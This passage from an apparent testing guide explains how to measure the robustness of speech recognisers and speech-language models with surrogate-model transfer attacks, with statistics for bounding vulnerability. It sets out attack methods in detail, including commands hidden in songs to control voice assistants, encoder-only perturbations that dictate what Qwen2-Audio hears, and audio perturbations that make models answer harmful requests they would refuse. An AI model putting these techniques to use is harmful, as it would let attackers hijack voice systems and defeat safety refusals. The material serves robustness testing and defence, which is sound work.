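A product may also change the audio before its recogniser receives it. Prescott and colleagues studied neural codecs, networks that compress speech by replacing its features with the nearest entries from learned lists. They made perturbations on Whisper alone, with a cap of 0.001. Passing the perturbed audio through a codec reduced the WER from 38.5% to between 9% and 11%.

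Much of that apparent protection disappeared once the attack accounted for the codec properly. The codec chooses the nearest entry from a list, which gives no useful gradient, so an attacker has to approximate this step. A common shortcut is to compute gradients as if the codec left the audio unchanged. With this shortcut and a cap of 0.005, Whisper's WER stayed near 7%. When Prescott and colleagues instead used a weighted average of all the entries, which gives a usable gradient, the WER was generally much higher.

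If a tester suspects that the target uses such a codec, they can put an open one in front of the surrogate and optimise the attack through both. They should check that the attack works on this combination. Otherwise a poor approximation could make the target look robust, as a poor choice of surrogate could.

### Choosing by measured similarity

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose a formal rule for choosing surrogates. They argue that nobody can test every way a model might fail, so a tester should use some surrogates that are very similar to the target and some that are very different. The similar ones should share many of the target's weaknesses, and the different ones may reveal others.

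They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the activations inside two networks, meaning the numbers that their layers produce. In its simplest form, the calculation has three steps:

1. Run the same recordings through both models and keep the activations of one layer from each.
2. For each model, make a table of how alike its activations are for every pair of recordings, using their dot products, and centre the table so that every row and column averages zero.
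3. Compare the two tables, K and L, with the formula

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose each layer produces a single number, and for three recordings one model gives −1, 0 and 1 while the other gives −1, 1 and 0. The numerator is 1 and the denominator is 4, so the CKA is 0.25. If the second model gave 2, 0 and −2, the CKA would be 1, even though the numbers differ, because both models would represent the same recordings as similar. CKA can therefore compare layers of different sizes.

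Cox and Bunzel call a surrogate similar if its CKA with the target is at least about 0.55 and dissimilar if it is at most about 0.35. They recommend more than two surrogates, with at least one of each kind, and say five or more would be better. They also say testers should adjust the thresholds to their field. Their paper contains no experiments.

The suggested values come from image networks. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) compared every pair of 20 image classifiers and found CKA scores between 0.32 and 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Both thresholds are about two standard deviations from the mean. If the scores were normally distributed, only about four of the 190 pairs would reach 0.55, so most of the 20 networks would have no similar surrogate among the other 19.

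These scores average comparisons between layers at all depths, including the first layer of one network with the last layer of the other. Even two identical networks would score below 1, so 0.57 indicates more similarity than it seems to. Klause and Bunzel also tried averaging only over layers at similar depths, which gave scores from 0.40 to 0.75. Cox and Bunzel suggest thresholds of about 0.7 and 0.45 for this second average. Speech models would need their own thresholds for either average. The tester would also have to decide how to compare recordings of different lengths, for example by averaging each layer's activations over time, and that choice could change the scores.

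A more basic problem is that the link between CKA and transfer is weak even for images. Klause and Bunzel found signs of a correlation for some networks, such as AlexNet and the DenseNet family, but none for the ResNet and RegNet families, and no attack showed a consistent correlation across all the networks. A decision tree that used similarity and the number of layers predicted success rates accurately for two groups of attacks. But most attacks in those groups succeeded 92% to 94% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so always guessing the average would also have worked well. Oddly, transferred PGD succeeded more often when targeted (75%) than when untargeted (46%), even though the untargeted goal is easier.

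CKA may predict transfer poorly because it compares how two models represent ordinary inputs, while transfer depends on how their outputs change when an attacker alters those inputs. The rule also compares each surrogate only with the target, so two surrogates that both count as similar to the target could be nearly identical to each other, and the second would then add little.

A tester with black-box access can't apply the rule, because CKA needs the target's activations. A developer could compute the scores for a list of open models and give an outside evaluator only the results. For the reasons above, those scores would supplement a transfer test with several surrogates but couldn't justify leaving out a whole family of models.

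### What a tester can do with black-box access

The product's documentation is the easiest place to start. It may name the architecture or the training data, and licence notices sometimes list open-source components. The supported languages, maximum recording length and output format (such as whether it includes punctuation or timestamps) can also narrow the possibilities.

Transcript errors also give clues to the target's design. Nafez and colleagues found that, under attack, Whisper mostly inserts repeated or unrelated text, while CTC models mostly substitute or delete words. WER alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of model. The CTC model MMS-1B reached 171.0% on Portuguese because it broke single words into several malformed pieces, each of which counted as an insertion. The tester therefore has to check whether the inserted text consists of fluent phrases or fragments.

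The tester may not need adversarial audio for this. Xie and colleagues note that Whisper-small had a higher WER on clean LibriSpeech than the CTC models, mainly because it occasionally invented words on short recordings. A batch of short, clean or mildly noisy clips might therefore show the pattern.

These clues can mislead. If a product uses a language model to correct its transcripts, a CTC recogniser might produce fluent mistakes, and a filter for repeated text could hide the most obvious sign of a decoder like Whisper's. Nafez and colleagues described the errors of models whose design they already knew, which is easier than identifying an unknown one. Using the clues to decide how many surrogates to take from each family is safer than using them to exclude a family. The tester should also report any queries made to gather them, because an attacker who never sees a transcript could not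 gather clues this way.

For a target of unknown design, a reasonable set would include a Whisper model, a self-supervised CTC model and a recogniser with neither Whisper's design nor self-supervised pretraining. If the target is multilingual, the surrogates should be too. If the budget allows, a second model from each family would help show whether a poor result comes from the family or from one unsuitable surrogate. A tester who can query the target freely could also train a surrogate on its outputs, but the test would no longer represent an attacker who gets no feedback from the target.

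The tester can attack all the surrogates together or make separate audio on each. A joint attack captures more of the features that the surrogates share, as Jin and colleagues note, but it can dilute the contribution of the best surrogate. Suppose the target's gradient has a cosine of 0.9 with one surrogate's gradient and 0.05 with another's, and the two surrogates' gradients are equally long and at right angles. A step along their sum has a cosine of about 0.67 with the target's gradient. That is a sensible compromise for an attacker who has only one attempt and doesn't know which surrogate is closer, but a tester who submits separate audio from each surrogate can include the attack whose gradient has a cosine of 0.9 with the target's.

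Using both approaches requires more submissions. With 1,000 recordings and three surrogates, the tester would submit 3,000 files from the separate attacks, 1,000 from the joint attack and 1,000 clean recordings. If the tester reports the worst result for each recording, a random-noise comparison with the same four attempts per recording adds another 4,000 files.

### A test of varied surrogates from 2024

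Fang and colleagues used a varied set of surrogates for their attack, ZQ-Attack. They reasoned that convolutional networks are good at detecting local features of sound and Transformers at using the wider context, so a perturbation that fools both should work on more targets. They chose the small versions of four open recognisers. Two of them, ContextNet and Citrinet, are convolutional. The other two are Conformers, one with CTC and one with a transducer, a decoder that also uses the text transcribed so far.

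The attack hides a spoken command in a song. It first mixes synthetic speech of the command into the song, searching for the lowest volume and best position at which all four surrogates transcribe the command exactly. It then optimises the perturbation on each surrogate in turn and keeps a file only if all four still output the command.

Of the 16 open recognisers that the attack fooled, ten were larger versions of the surrogates. Two others, Jasper and QuartzNet, were convolutional, like two of the surrogates. The four Whisper models are the best test of a different design, and their average SNR was between 17.9 dB for the base version and 23.7 dB for the large one. The attack also worked for all ten commands on four commercial transcription services, at an average of 21.9 dB, and through a loudspeaker on two voice assistants, at 15.8 dB. One of the four services ran an open Whisper model,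 so its design was public. These results are for 2024 systems, which the providers may have changed since.

Fang and colleagues counted a command as successful if at least one of its files produced an exact transcript, so a success rate of 100% does not mean that every file worked. In the test on voice assistants, they made ten files for each command and played each file up to three times. On average, 6.6 of the ten worked. Counting by command is appropriate when an attacker can try repeatedly, but it hides differences between targets. If each file had an independent 30% chance of success, about 97% of commands would have at least one success in ten.

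All four surrogates already transcribe the spoken command before any optimisation, so some of the success on other models may come from the command itself. The Whisper results fit this explanation. Larger Whisper models were harder to damage in Olivier and Raj's white-box tests, yet ZQ-Attack needed less power to fool them, which could be because they are better at recognising quiet speech. Fang and colleagues themselves suggest that stronger recognisers are better at picking up subtle perturbations.

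People could also hear some of the commands. In a test with 38 listeners, those using headphones reported background speech in 46% of the altered songs and recognised the command in 23% after hearing the song twice. Through a loudspeaker, the figures were 15% and 4%. Listeners judged about 92% of the unaltered songs normal, compared with 13% or fewer of the altered ones.

Fang and colleagues also varied the number of surrogates, using one song and the same ten commands. They averaged the results over every choice of one or two models from the four. Success rose from 81% with one surrogate to 99% with two and 100% with four. The perturbation also became quieter, by about 2.4 dB with the second surrogate and a further 3 dB with all four. Since every version of the attack began with the spoken command, the 81% probably overstates how much a single surrogate contributes. The improvement from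 adding surrogates is better evidence, because the starting method was the same each time.

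## Testing speech-language models through surrogates

A speech-language model replies to spoken input, so a perturbation can change the reply as well as cause transcription errors. The tester has to decide which kind of failure to measure before choosing surrogates, because an attack that causes one kind can prevent another.

### Misheard words, wrong answers and failures to refuse

The model may mishear the request even without an attack. In one example from *SpeechGuard*, an Amazon study by Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024), a user asked how urbanization affects local water systems, and the model replied about the "organization of facts". The tester can measure mishearing alone by instructing the model to transcribe each recording and computing the WER, as for a recogniser.

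The model may also give a wrong or unhelpful answer. This is easy to score with multiple-choice questions, but a person or another language model has to grade open-ended answers.

Finally, the model may comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse, but only if it understands the request. In another example from Peri and colleagues, a model answered a question about laundering money with harmless but irrelevant information about lending money. An untargeted attack that garbled every harmful request would therefore make a model look safer. An attack on refusals has to keep the request intelligible and push the reply towards compliance, so it is closer to a targeted attack, and targeted attacks transfer less well between recognisers.

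### Parts that the surrogate and target may share

A typical speech-language model has a speech encoder, a language model and a connector between them. The connector, often a few small layers, converts the encoder's output into a form the language model accepts. In some models, a quantiser first replaces each of the encoder's feature vectors with an entry from a learned list, as in a neural codec. The encoder and quantiser together form a speech tokenizer.

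Developers often take the encoder or the language model from a public release and train the connector themselves. A surrogate may therefore share the target's encoder, its language model, both or neither. A surrogate with the same encoder has the same weaknesses in processing audio. One that shares only the language model may refuse similar requests, but it processes audio with a different encoder.

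An exact copy of the encoder can be enough to control what the whole model hears. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open speech-language model that uses the Whisper-large-v3 encoder. They took gradients from the encoder and none from the language model. For each of three short phrases, they optimised a single perturbation that they could add to any recording. It had to bring the encoder's output close to its output for synthetic speech of the phrase. Their loss averages the mismatch over the L frames of the encoder's output:

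loss = (1/L) Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two outputs in frame t)

An attack counted as a success when the model's transcript matched the phrase exactly, apart from spelling variants of one product name. The success rates, averaged over three collections of unseen recordings, were 73%, 93% and 92%. Random noise with the same cap never succeeded.

These rates describe what the model recognized in the audio. Ziv and colleagues did not test refusals, and they did not measure transfer because they used the target's own encoder. They capped the change to each audio sample at 0.02, which allows fairly loud perturbations. On recordings like Gao and colleagues', a perturbation at this limit would have an SNR of about 15 dB.

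### Transferred attacks on refusals

Peri and colleagues measured refusals directly. They built four speech-language models around the same frozen encoder, two with the language model Flan-T5 and two with Mistral. One Flan-T5 model lacked a transcription training stage that the other three models had. One Mistral model had extra safety training on text.

The researchers started with 180 harmful questions that two leading language models had both declined to answer. Fifteen speakers read the questions aloud. Each question appears at two sampling rates, so the resulting 360 recordings are not independent tests. The researchers scored each model only on the recordings it had first answered safely. An attack succeeded if the model's new reply was both unsafe and relevant to the question.

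The attack used up to 100 steps of projected gradient descent and stopped at the first reply that met this criterion. The table gives success rates. The noise column counts a recording as a failure if any of three noisy versions produced a harmful reply.

| Target | From Flan-T5 without transcription stage | From Flan-T5 | From Mistral | From Mistral with safety training | Target's own gradients | Random noise, 60 dB |
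|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 without transcription stage | – | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 93.4% | 0.3% |
| Flan-T5 | 6.0% | – | 2.3% | 1.7% | 95.2% | 2.8% |
| Mistral | 17.8% | 14.2% | – | 19.5% | 96.6% | 2.7% |
| Mistral with safety training | 11.6% | 6.6% | 11.9% | – | 97.0% | 5.0% |

Peri and colleagues give the average transfer rate as 10%, though the plain mean of the twelve pairs is 8.0%. Neither average describes the pairs well, because transferred attacks succeeded on 7% to 20% of recordings against the Mistral models but on only 0% to 6% against the Flan-T5 models. The two attacks from Mistral models on the second Flan-T5 model did no better than noise.

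The shared encoder and similar training data should have helped these attacks transfer, but the way the researchers made the audio probably worked against it. Each attack stopped as soon as the surrogate produced a harmful reply, so the perturbation was only just strong enough for that surrogate. The average SNR was 62 to 68 dB, which means the perturbation's amplitude was less than a thousandth of the speech's. When the researchers added white noise at 60 dB as a defence, the success rate of the white-box attacks fell from 90–94% to 3–8%. A perturbation that such faint noise can undo is unlikely to survive a change of language model. More attacks might transfer if a tester kept optimising after the first success and allowed a louder perturbation, so the 8% average is a poor guide to what an attacker without the weights could achieve.

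Loudness may also explain part of the asymmetry in the table. Perturbations made on Flan-T5 worked on Mistral far more often than those made on Mistral worked on Flan-T5, and they had about 2.5 to 4 times as much energy. But the highest transfer rate, 19.5%, came from one of the quietest sets of perturbations, which was transferred between two models that both used Mistral.

### Random noise and SpeechGPT

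Peri and colleagues then tried the perturbations on SpeechGPT, a public model from another group. Before any attack, the model had answered only 158 of the 360 recordings safely and relevantly.

| Audio sent to SpeechGPT | Harmful replies | Tries per recording |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations from Flan-T5 without transcription stage | 6.3% | 1 |
| Perturbations from Flan-T5 | 10.4% | 1 |
| Random noise, 30 dB | 20.3% | 3 |
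| Random noise, 60 dB | 22.2% | 3 |

They concluded that the transferred perturbations were less effective than noise, but noise had three tries. If each try had the same independent chance r of success on every recording, the chance of at least one success in three would be 1 − (1 − r)³. Setting this equal to 20.3% and 22.2% gives single-try rates of 7.3% and 8.0%, which lie between the two transfer results of 6.3% and 10.4%. If instead noise succeeded on the same recordings every time, its single-try rates would be the full 20.3% and 22.2%. The experiment therefore can't show that noise was more effective than the perturbations, but it leaves no reason to credit the transfer results to the attack.

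The 30 dB noise had a thousand times the power of the 60 dB noise but caused slightly fewer failures. This suggests that many of SpeechGPT's safe replies were borderline, and that almost any change to the input, or random variation in the model's word choice, could produce a different reply. Keeping only recordings that the model first answered safely adds to the problem. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to some question 10% of the time at random. The question will usually pass the first check, but the model will still fail it 10% of the time when the same clean audio is run again. Testers should therefore resubmit the clean recordings as many times as they submit each attack, and report how many replies become harmful without any perturbation.

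Noise also matched a gradient attack in a later test. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for audio-language models, reports that on a set of spoken harmful requests to an undefended Qwen2-Audio, random noise had a success rate of 27.2% and projected gradient descent had 24.4%. The noise had at least four times the power that the attack's cap allowed, so this comparison is uneven too. A tester who ran only the gradient attack might still have blamed the optimised perturbation for failures that ordinary noise can cause.

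### Errors by the judge

Reading hundreds of replies takes a long time, so researchers often use another language model to label them. Peri and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 2.1 to label whether each reply was safe and whether it was relevant. To check its labels, four of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of questions and replies by hand. Claude's labels had an F1 score above 80% when measured against theirs.

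The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged replies that are real failures, with recall, the share of real failures that the judge flags. It does not determine the false alarm rate, the share of acceptable replies that the judge wrongly flags, which matters most when real failures are rare. Suppose a judge has a precision of 75% and a recall of 90%, for an F1 of 82%. If 10 of 100 replies are harmful, the judge catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 3 of the 90 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of about 3%. If 50 are harmful, a judge with the same precision and recall wrongly flags 15 of the 50 harmless ones, a rate of 30%.

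A tester who knows both error rates can correct the result. Let p be the true share of harmful replies, s the share of harmful replies that the judge flags and f the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. The reported rate is then

reported = s·p + f·(1 − p), so p = (reported − f) / (s − f)

With s = 95% and f = 5%, a reported rate of 90% corresponds to a true rate of 94%, but a reported rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of only 5.6%. This judge is accurate enough to show that white-box attacks nearly always work, but its errors could account for almost half of the success rate reported for a typical transfer attack.

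Peri and colleagues' validation of the judge leaves some doubt about the low rates in particular. They chose the judge's instructions by comparing F1 scores on the same 100 pairs, so the judge probably does somewhat worse on new replies. All the replies in those pairs came from their own models, while SpeechGPT's replies were more often irrelevant. The judge also had up to 100 chances to flag a reply by mistake in each white-box attack, but only one in each transferred attack.

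Grading ordinary answers raises similar problems. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) perturbed the soundtrack of videos and asked models questions about them. Seven attacks on one model succeeded on 10% to 96% of multiple-choice questions and 42% to 59% of open-ended ones, where a language model judged the answers. The attack that succeeded on 10% of the multiple-choice questions succeeded on 50% of the open-ended ones. Some of the open-ended successes may come from new wording or inconsistent judging. Chance can't explain most of them, since attacks trained on music recordings changed as few as 22% of the same model's open-ended answers. A second run without an attack would show how much of that 22% is chance.

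People should check a random sample of the judge's labels for each condition, including replies it labeled safe. Using one judge for the attack, the noise and the repeated clean audio removes some of the error from the comparison if the judge is equally accurate on all three. But it may be less accurate on perturbed audio, which can produce garbled replies that are harder to label.

### Encoders and tokenizers as surrogates

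Attacking an encoder takes much less memory and time than attacking a complete speech-language model. In Ziv and colleagues' tests, leaving out the language model halved the memory needed and made each step 3.7 times as fast. A tester can therefore use several encoders, which makes sense when the target's encoder is unknown.

Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, combined four surrogates: the encoder of a public speech tokenizer, HuBERT, Whisper's encoder and a fixed calculation of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. Their attack perturbs the audio to lower the cosine similarity between its features and those of the clean audio, summed over the four surrogates. It needs no transcript or chosen reply. It also penalizes the perturbation wherever it is too loud for the speech to mask it from a listener.

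They tested the audio on nine recognisers, but two of these, HuBERT and Whisper, were also sources of surrogates. The table gives averages for the other seven, three of which are closed commercial services. Including HuBERT and Whisper raises the average WER on one English collection to 61.3%.

| Recordings | Clean | Random noise, about 15 dB | Attack, about 16 to 18 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, one speaker | 2.5% | 3.6% | 40.6% |
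| English, many speakers | 2.3% | 4.9% | 60.2% |
| Chinese, many speakers | 1.5% | 4.1% | 42.5% |

The noise was slightly louder than the attack, so loudness can't explain the difference. However, results varied widely around the averages. On Chinese speech, the WER was 6.3% for one closed service and 144.6% for an open model.

Zhang and colleagues also asked four speech-language models to transcribe the audio. The average WER across 11 combinations of model and recordings was 58.3%. On the single-speaker English recordings, Qwen2-Audio's WER rose from 3.0% to 97.3%. Its encoder comes from Whisper, so the surrogates included a model closely related to that encoder. The closed model Gemini 3 Flash reached a WER of 81.3% on Chinese speech, but nobody outside Google can say whether its encoder resembles any of the surrogates.

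For a test of answers, the researchers used 100 audio questions and had another language model score the replies.

| Model | Clean audio | Perturbed audio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.63 | 4.58 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.73 | 5.23 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 8.14 | 6.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Scores fell by 24% to 32%. This is good evidence that encoder surrogates can reveal weaknesses in several complete models, including a closed one. The evidence is weaker than for transcription because this test had no random-noise control. Zhang and colleagues did not test refusals, and their attack would be poorly suited to testing them because it garbles speech.

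The perturbation was also audible. Twenty volunteers rated four altered recordings at 3.0 out of 5 for sound quality and 4.3 for how well the words matched the original. The researchers compare the noise to that of a café and don't claim that it would go unnoticed.

### How perturbations spread between encoders

Zhang and colleagues looked for a direction shared by the surrogates' gradients. On 30 recordings, a perturbation along that direction alone raised HuBERT's WER to 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack and 26% for the attack without its shared part. This fits the explanation that transfer depends on the angle between the models' gradients. But HuBERT was one of the surrogates, so the experiment does not show that the direction also matters for an unseen target.

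They also measured how far the perturbation moved each encoder's features, and the results give a reason not to use such measures as a score. HuBERT's final-layer features had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 with those for clean speech. Whisper's similarity was still 0.85, yet its WER exceeded 100%. Counts of changed tokens can instead overstate the damage. Random noise changed 56% of the tokens from the public tokenizer but did little harm to most recognisers.

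Hussain and colleagues conclude that attacks on encoders do not transfer between architectures, because the cosine similarities between clean and perturbed features were mostly 0.6 or higher on other models' encoders. But Whisper's results show that a transcript can be useless even when the similarity is higher than that. Counting how many of the other models' answers changed would have been a better test.

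They did measure answers for a different attack, which produces one perturbation for all recordings to lower the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

| Perturbation made on | VideoLLaMA2 | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 10.3% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.0% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.8% | 3.8% | 4.4% |

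Hussain and colleagues describe this as limited transfer, but the attack was weak even on the models it was made for. Perturbations made on Qwen3-Omni changed 3.8% of Qwen2.5-Omni's answers, about three-quarters of the 5.1% changed by perturbations made with Qwen2.5-Omni's own gradients. The models also received the video, which may have been enough to answer many of the questions. The perturbation made on VideoLLaMA2 had about 14 times the energy of the original sound, so some answers may have changed simply because it drowned out the soundtrack. The results neither confirm nor contradict the stronger transfer that Zhang and colleagues found.

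### A hardened tokenizer

Zhang and colleagues propose training the tokenizer to resist perturbations, which would protect any language model that uses it. Their tokenizer, ROSETok, first learns to turn noisy speech into features close to those that Whisper's encoder produces for the clean version, then trains on 2,000 recordings altered by their own attack. They connected several tokenizers to a small language model, trained it on clean speech and measured how well it identified the purpose of spoken commands.

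| Tokenizer | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToken, an earlier noise-resistant design | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok, first stage only | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, both stages | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

StableToken lost almost none of its score to random noise but nearly two-thirds to the attack, so a developer who tested only with noise would have chosen it. The 62.4 from ROSETok's first stage is the fairer measure of general robustness because that stage used no adversarial audio, whereas the second stage trained on the same attack as the test. As with the hardened recognisers, a fair release test would add perturbations made on a separately trained copy of ROSETok.

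### Choosing surrogates for each kind of failure

To test for misheard words and wrong answers, a tester can begin with several public encoders, including Whisper's. To test refusals, at least one surrogate should be a complete speech-language model with safety training, because an encoder alone can't refuse a request. Peri and colleagues' highest transfer rate came from a pair of models that shared both an encoder and a language model, so the best candidate is a public model built from the target's likely components. One pair is weak evidence, however, and a second surrogate with a different language model would guard against a wrong guess about the target's components.

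If the target also accepts typed input, the tester can distinguish speech recognition errors from failures to refuse. The tester first prompts the target to transcribe the perturbed recording, then types that transcript as a new request. If the typed request gets the same wrong answer, a recognition error is the likely cause. If the transcript is correct and the target refuses the typed request but complies with the spoken one, the perturbation has probably affected the refusal itself. This test is imperfect because the instruction to transcribe may change how the model processes the audio.

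## Estimating the target's robustness from transfer results

After a scoring run, the tester uses the target's transcripts to judge how robust it is. Transferred audio can prove that a target is vulnerable but not that it is robust. Testers can try to estimate the white-box ceiling from transfer results, but little published evidence supports doing so.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

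Take one recording, a limit on the perturbation's loudness and a definition of failure, such as a WER above 50%. Then define three values, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- S: the surrogate fails on the adversarial audio that the tester made with it.
- T: the target fails on the same audio.
- V: the target fails on at least one perturbation within the limit, including perturbations that nobody has tried.

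Averaged over all the recordings, S is the attack's success rate on the surrogate, T is the transfer rate, and V is the target's vulnerability to the best possible attack. A tester can measure S and T directly. V usually matters most for a release decision, but nobody can measure it exactly, because that would mean trying every permitted perturbation.

Even a white-box test can underestimate V. When Xie and colleagues attacked wav2vec 2.0 after two seconds of speech, with no processing delay, PGD produced a WER of 14.46%, less than half the 32.72% their generator produced.

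### Why transfer gives a lower bound

Whenever T is 1, V is also 1, because the transferred perturbation is one of the permitted ones. When T is 0, V can be 0 or 1. The transfer rate therefore can't exceed the target's vulnerability on the tested recordings. Likewise, transferred audio can't raise the WER on a recording more than the most damaging permitted perturbation would.

The argument holds only if the finished audio file stays within the loudness limit and the target gives the same output each time it receives the same audio. If the output varies at random, as it can with speech-language models, the tester has to allow for failures that also occur in repeated runs of the clean audio.

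Pooling the results from several surrogates gives a higher, more informative lower bound on the target's vulnerability. Suppose audio from one surrogate makes the target fail on recordings 1, 2 and 3 out of ten, and audio from another makes it fail on recordings 3 and 4. The transfer rates are 30% and 20%, but the target has failed on four different recordings, so its vulnerability is at least 40%. To pool WERs, the tester takes the transcript with the most errors for each recording, adds up the errors and divides by the total number of spoken words.

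Pooling over attack methods helps in the same way, because the best method varies. Nafez and colleagues ran eight methods on the public base model. Of these, PGD with 1,000 steps did the least damage to the hardened Polish Whisper-medium (22.5% WER) and the most to the Portuguese one (25.3%). In Xie and colleagues' tests on HuBERT, a single fixed perturbation was weaker than the generator's audio on average but stronger in two of the twelve timing settings.

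A pooled rate can be higher than a typical attacker would achieve. An attacker who can submit only one version of a recording, and gets no feedback, would achieve the transfer rate of whichever surrogate they chose.

Transfer results don't set an upper bound on vulnerability, so the target may be more vulnerable than they suggest. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns about this for defences that transform an image before classifying it. If a tester makes adversarial images on the original classifier and transfers them to the defended one, the defence can look robust only because its weaknesses differ from the original's. The accuracy of one defence based on randomness fell from 36% in its original evaluation to less than 1% under a stronger attack. A tester could make the same mistake with a speech product that filters its audio by using the unfiltered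 recogniser as the only surrogate.

### Sampling error

The lower bound so far covers only the tested recordings, and a developer also needs to know about speech that nobody has tested. Suppose the attack fails on all of 200 independent recordings. If its true transfer rate on similar speech were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

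This is the 95% upper limit, meaning that if the true transfer rate were any higher, a result of no successes would occur less than one time in 20. A common shortcut is to estimate the limit as 3 divided by the number of recordings, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 recordings with no successes.

The 1.5% applies only to the attack that the tester ran, and a better attack could have a much higher success rate. Wong and Shen's snippet from Whisper-tiny never silenced Whisper-small, but the one from Whisper-small itself nearly always did. Testing ten times as many recordings would have lowered the upper limit for the first snippet but wouldn't have helped the tester find the second.

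When some attacks succeed, only the lower end of the transfer rate's confidence interval is also a limit on the target's vulnerability. If pooled audio makes the target fail on 40 of 200 recordings, the transfer rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 26%. Vulnerability can't be lower than the transfer rate, so 15% is also a lower limit on vulnerability for similar speech. The 26% is an upper limit only for this set of attacks, since other attacks might succeed more often.

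With three surrogates, 200 recordings produce 600 submissions, but the sample size is still 200, because a recording that is easy to disrupt with one surrogate's audio is often easy to disrupt with another's.

These intervals also assume that the recordings resemble the speech the product will receive. Xie and colleagues trained a generator on LibriSpeech and tested it against wav2vec 2.0, again after two seconds of speech. The attack raised the WER by at least 10 percentage points on 77.0% of LibriSpeech recordings and 97.8% of English Common Voice recordings. The Common Voice speakers had more varied accents and microphones, and the model's clean WER on their speech was about 26%. Each test set had more than 1,500 recordings, so sampling error can't explain the difference. A developer whose users sound more like the Common Voice speakers would have underestimated the attack's success rate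 by testing on LibriSpeech, however many recordings they used.

### Several recordings from each speaker

Recordings from the same person are not independent. If a perturbation works on one sentence in a speaker's voice, it may be more likely to work on the next. The tester can allow for this by resampling whole speakers, a form of the statistical method known as the bootstrap:

1. From a test set with 20 speakers, draw 20 at random, allowing the same speaker to come up more than once.
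2. Include all the recordings of each speaker drawn, as many times as that speaker came up.
3. Recalculate the transfer rate or WER.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For WER, step 3 means recalculating it from the total errors and total spoken words, not averaging the WERs of individual recordings. The two results can differ a lot. In Xie and colleagues' strongest setting, the WER over the whole test set was 35.63%, but the average of the individual WERs was 49.6%. Such differences arise partly because a few wrong words produce a very high WER in a short recording.

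Resampling doesn't work when there are no successes, because every new sample also contains none. The tester can count speakers instead of recordings. If the attack fails on every recording from 20 speakers, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 14% on the share of similar speakers for whom it would succeed at least once in the same number of recordings. With ten recordings per speaker, the upper limit on the transfer rate lies between 1.5% and 14%, depending on how alike the results from the same speaker are.

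The interval doesn't cover chance differences in how the tester made the attack. If the attack uses a trained generator, the tester should train it with more than one random seed and report the spread of the results.

### Calibration on stand-in targets

A transfer result that is only a lower bound may be far below the white-box ceiling. A tester can try to estimate the gap by repeating the test on stand-in targets, open models that the tester treats as closed:

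1. Send the same test audio, made on the same surrogates, to each stand-in and measure the transfer.
2. Attack each stand-in with its own gradients to measure its white-box ceiling.
3. Fit a relation that predicts the ceiling from the transfer result.
4. Leave out one stand-in at a time, refit the relation to the others and record how far it misses the ceiling of the model left out.

The simplest relation is a constant share r of the direct effect:

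r = (transfer WER − clean WER) / (direct WER − clean WER)

If r is the same for every model, the tester can divide the transferred rise in the target's WER by r to estimate the rise that a direct attack would cause.

### One correction factor for two models

Xie and colleagues' results for HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 allow a small test of this idea, because each model served as the surrogate for the other. The table covers attacks that began after the generator had received two seconds of speech. The shares are based on an assumed clean WER of 2%.

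| Target | Delay | Transfer WER | Direct WER | Share of direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | None | 19.04% | 25.17% | 74% |
| HuBERT | 0.5 seconds | 10.07% | 18.63% | 49% |
| HuBERT | 1 second | 10.76% | 25.42% | 37% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | None | 3.85% | 32.72% | 6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.5 seconds | 9.01% | 20.32% | 38% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 1 second | 11.99% | 18.95% | 59% |

With no delay, transfer produced 74% of the direct effect on HuBERT and 6% on wav2vec 2.0. A tester who applied HuBERT's 74% to wav2vec 2.0 would have predicted a direct WER of about 4.5%, when the actual figure was 32.72%. Using the 6% from wav2vec 2.0 to predict HuBERT's direct WER would have given about 285%, compared with an actual 25.17%.

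A separate factor for each model wouldn't solve the problem, because the shares also changed with the delay. With a one-second delay, wav2vec 2.0 had the higher share. Transfer to wav2vec 2.0 also grew stronger as the delay increased, which is odd because a delay gives the generator less recent information. The 6% may partly come from one generator that happened to transfer badly, and training it again would help to show whether it did.

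The share also depends on which direct attack is used as the denominator. At a delay of one second, a version of the generator that had wav2vec 2.0's own transcript of the altered window raised that model's WER to 23.40%. Using this version as the direct attack lowers the share from 59% to 47%.

Other authors define the ratio differently. Xie and colleagues divide the WER on the target by the WER on the surrogate, without subtracting clean errors. With no delay, this gives 58% for transfer to HuBERT and 15% for transfer to wav2vec 2.0, instead of 74% and 6%. Their ratio measures how much of an attack's strength survives the change of model, not how close it comes to a direct attack on the target. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020), which covers fine-tuned models, uses

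γ = (a_b − a_w) / a_w

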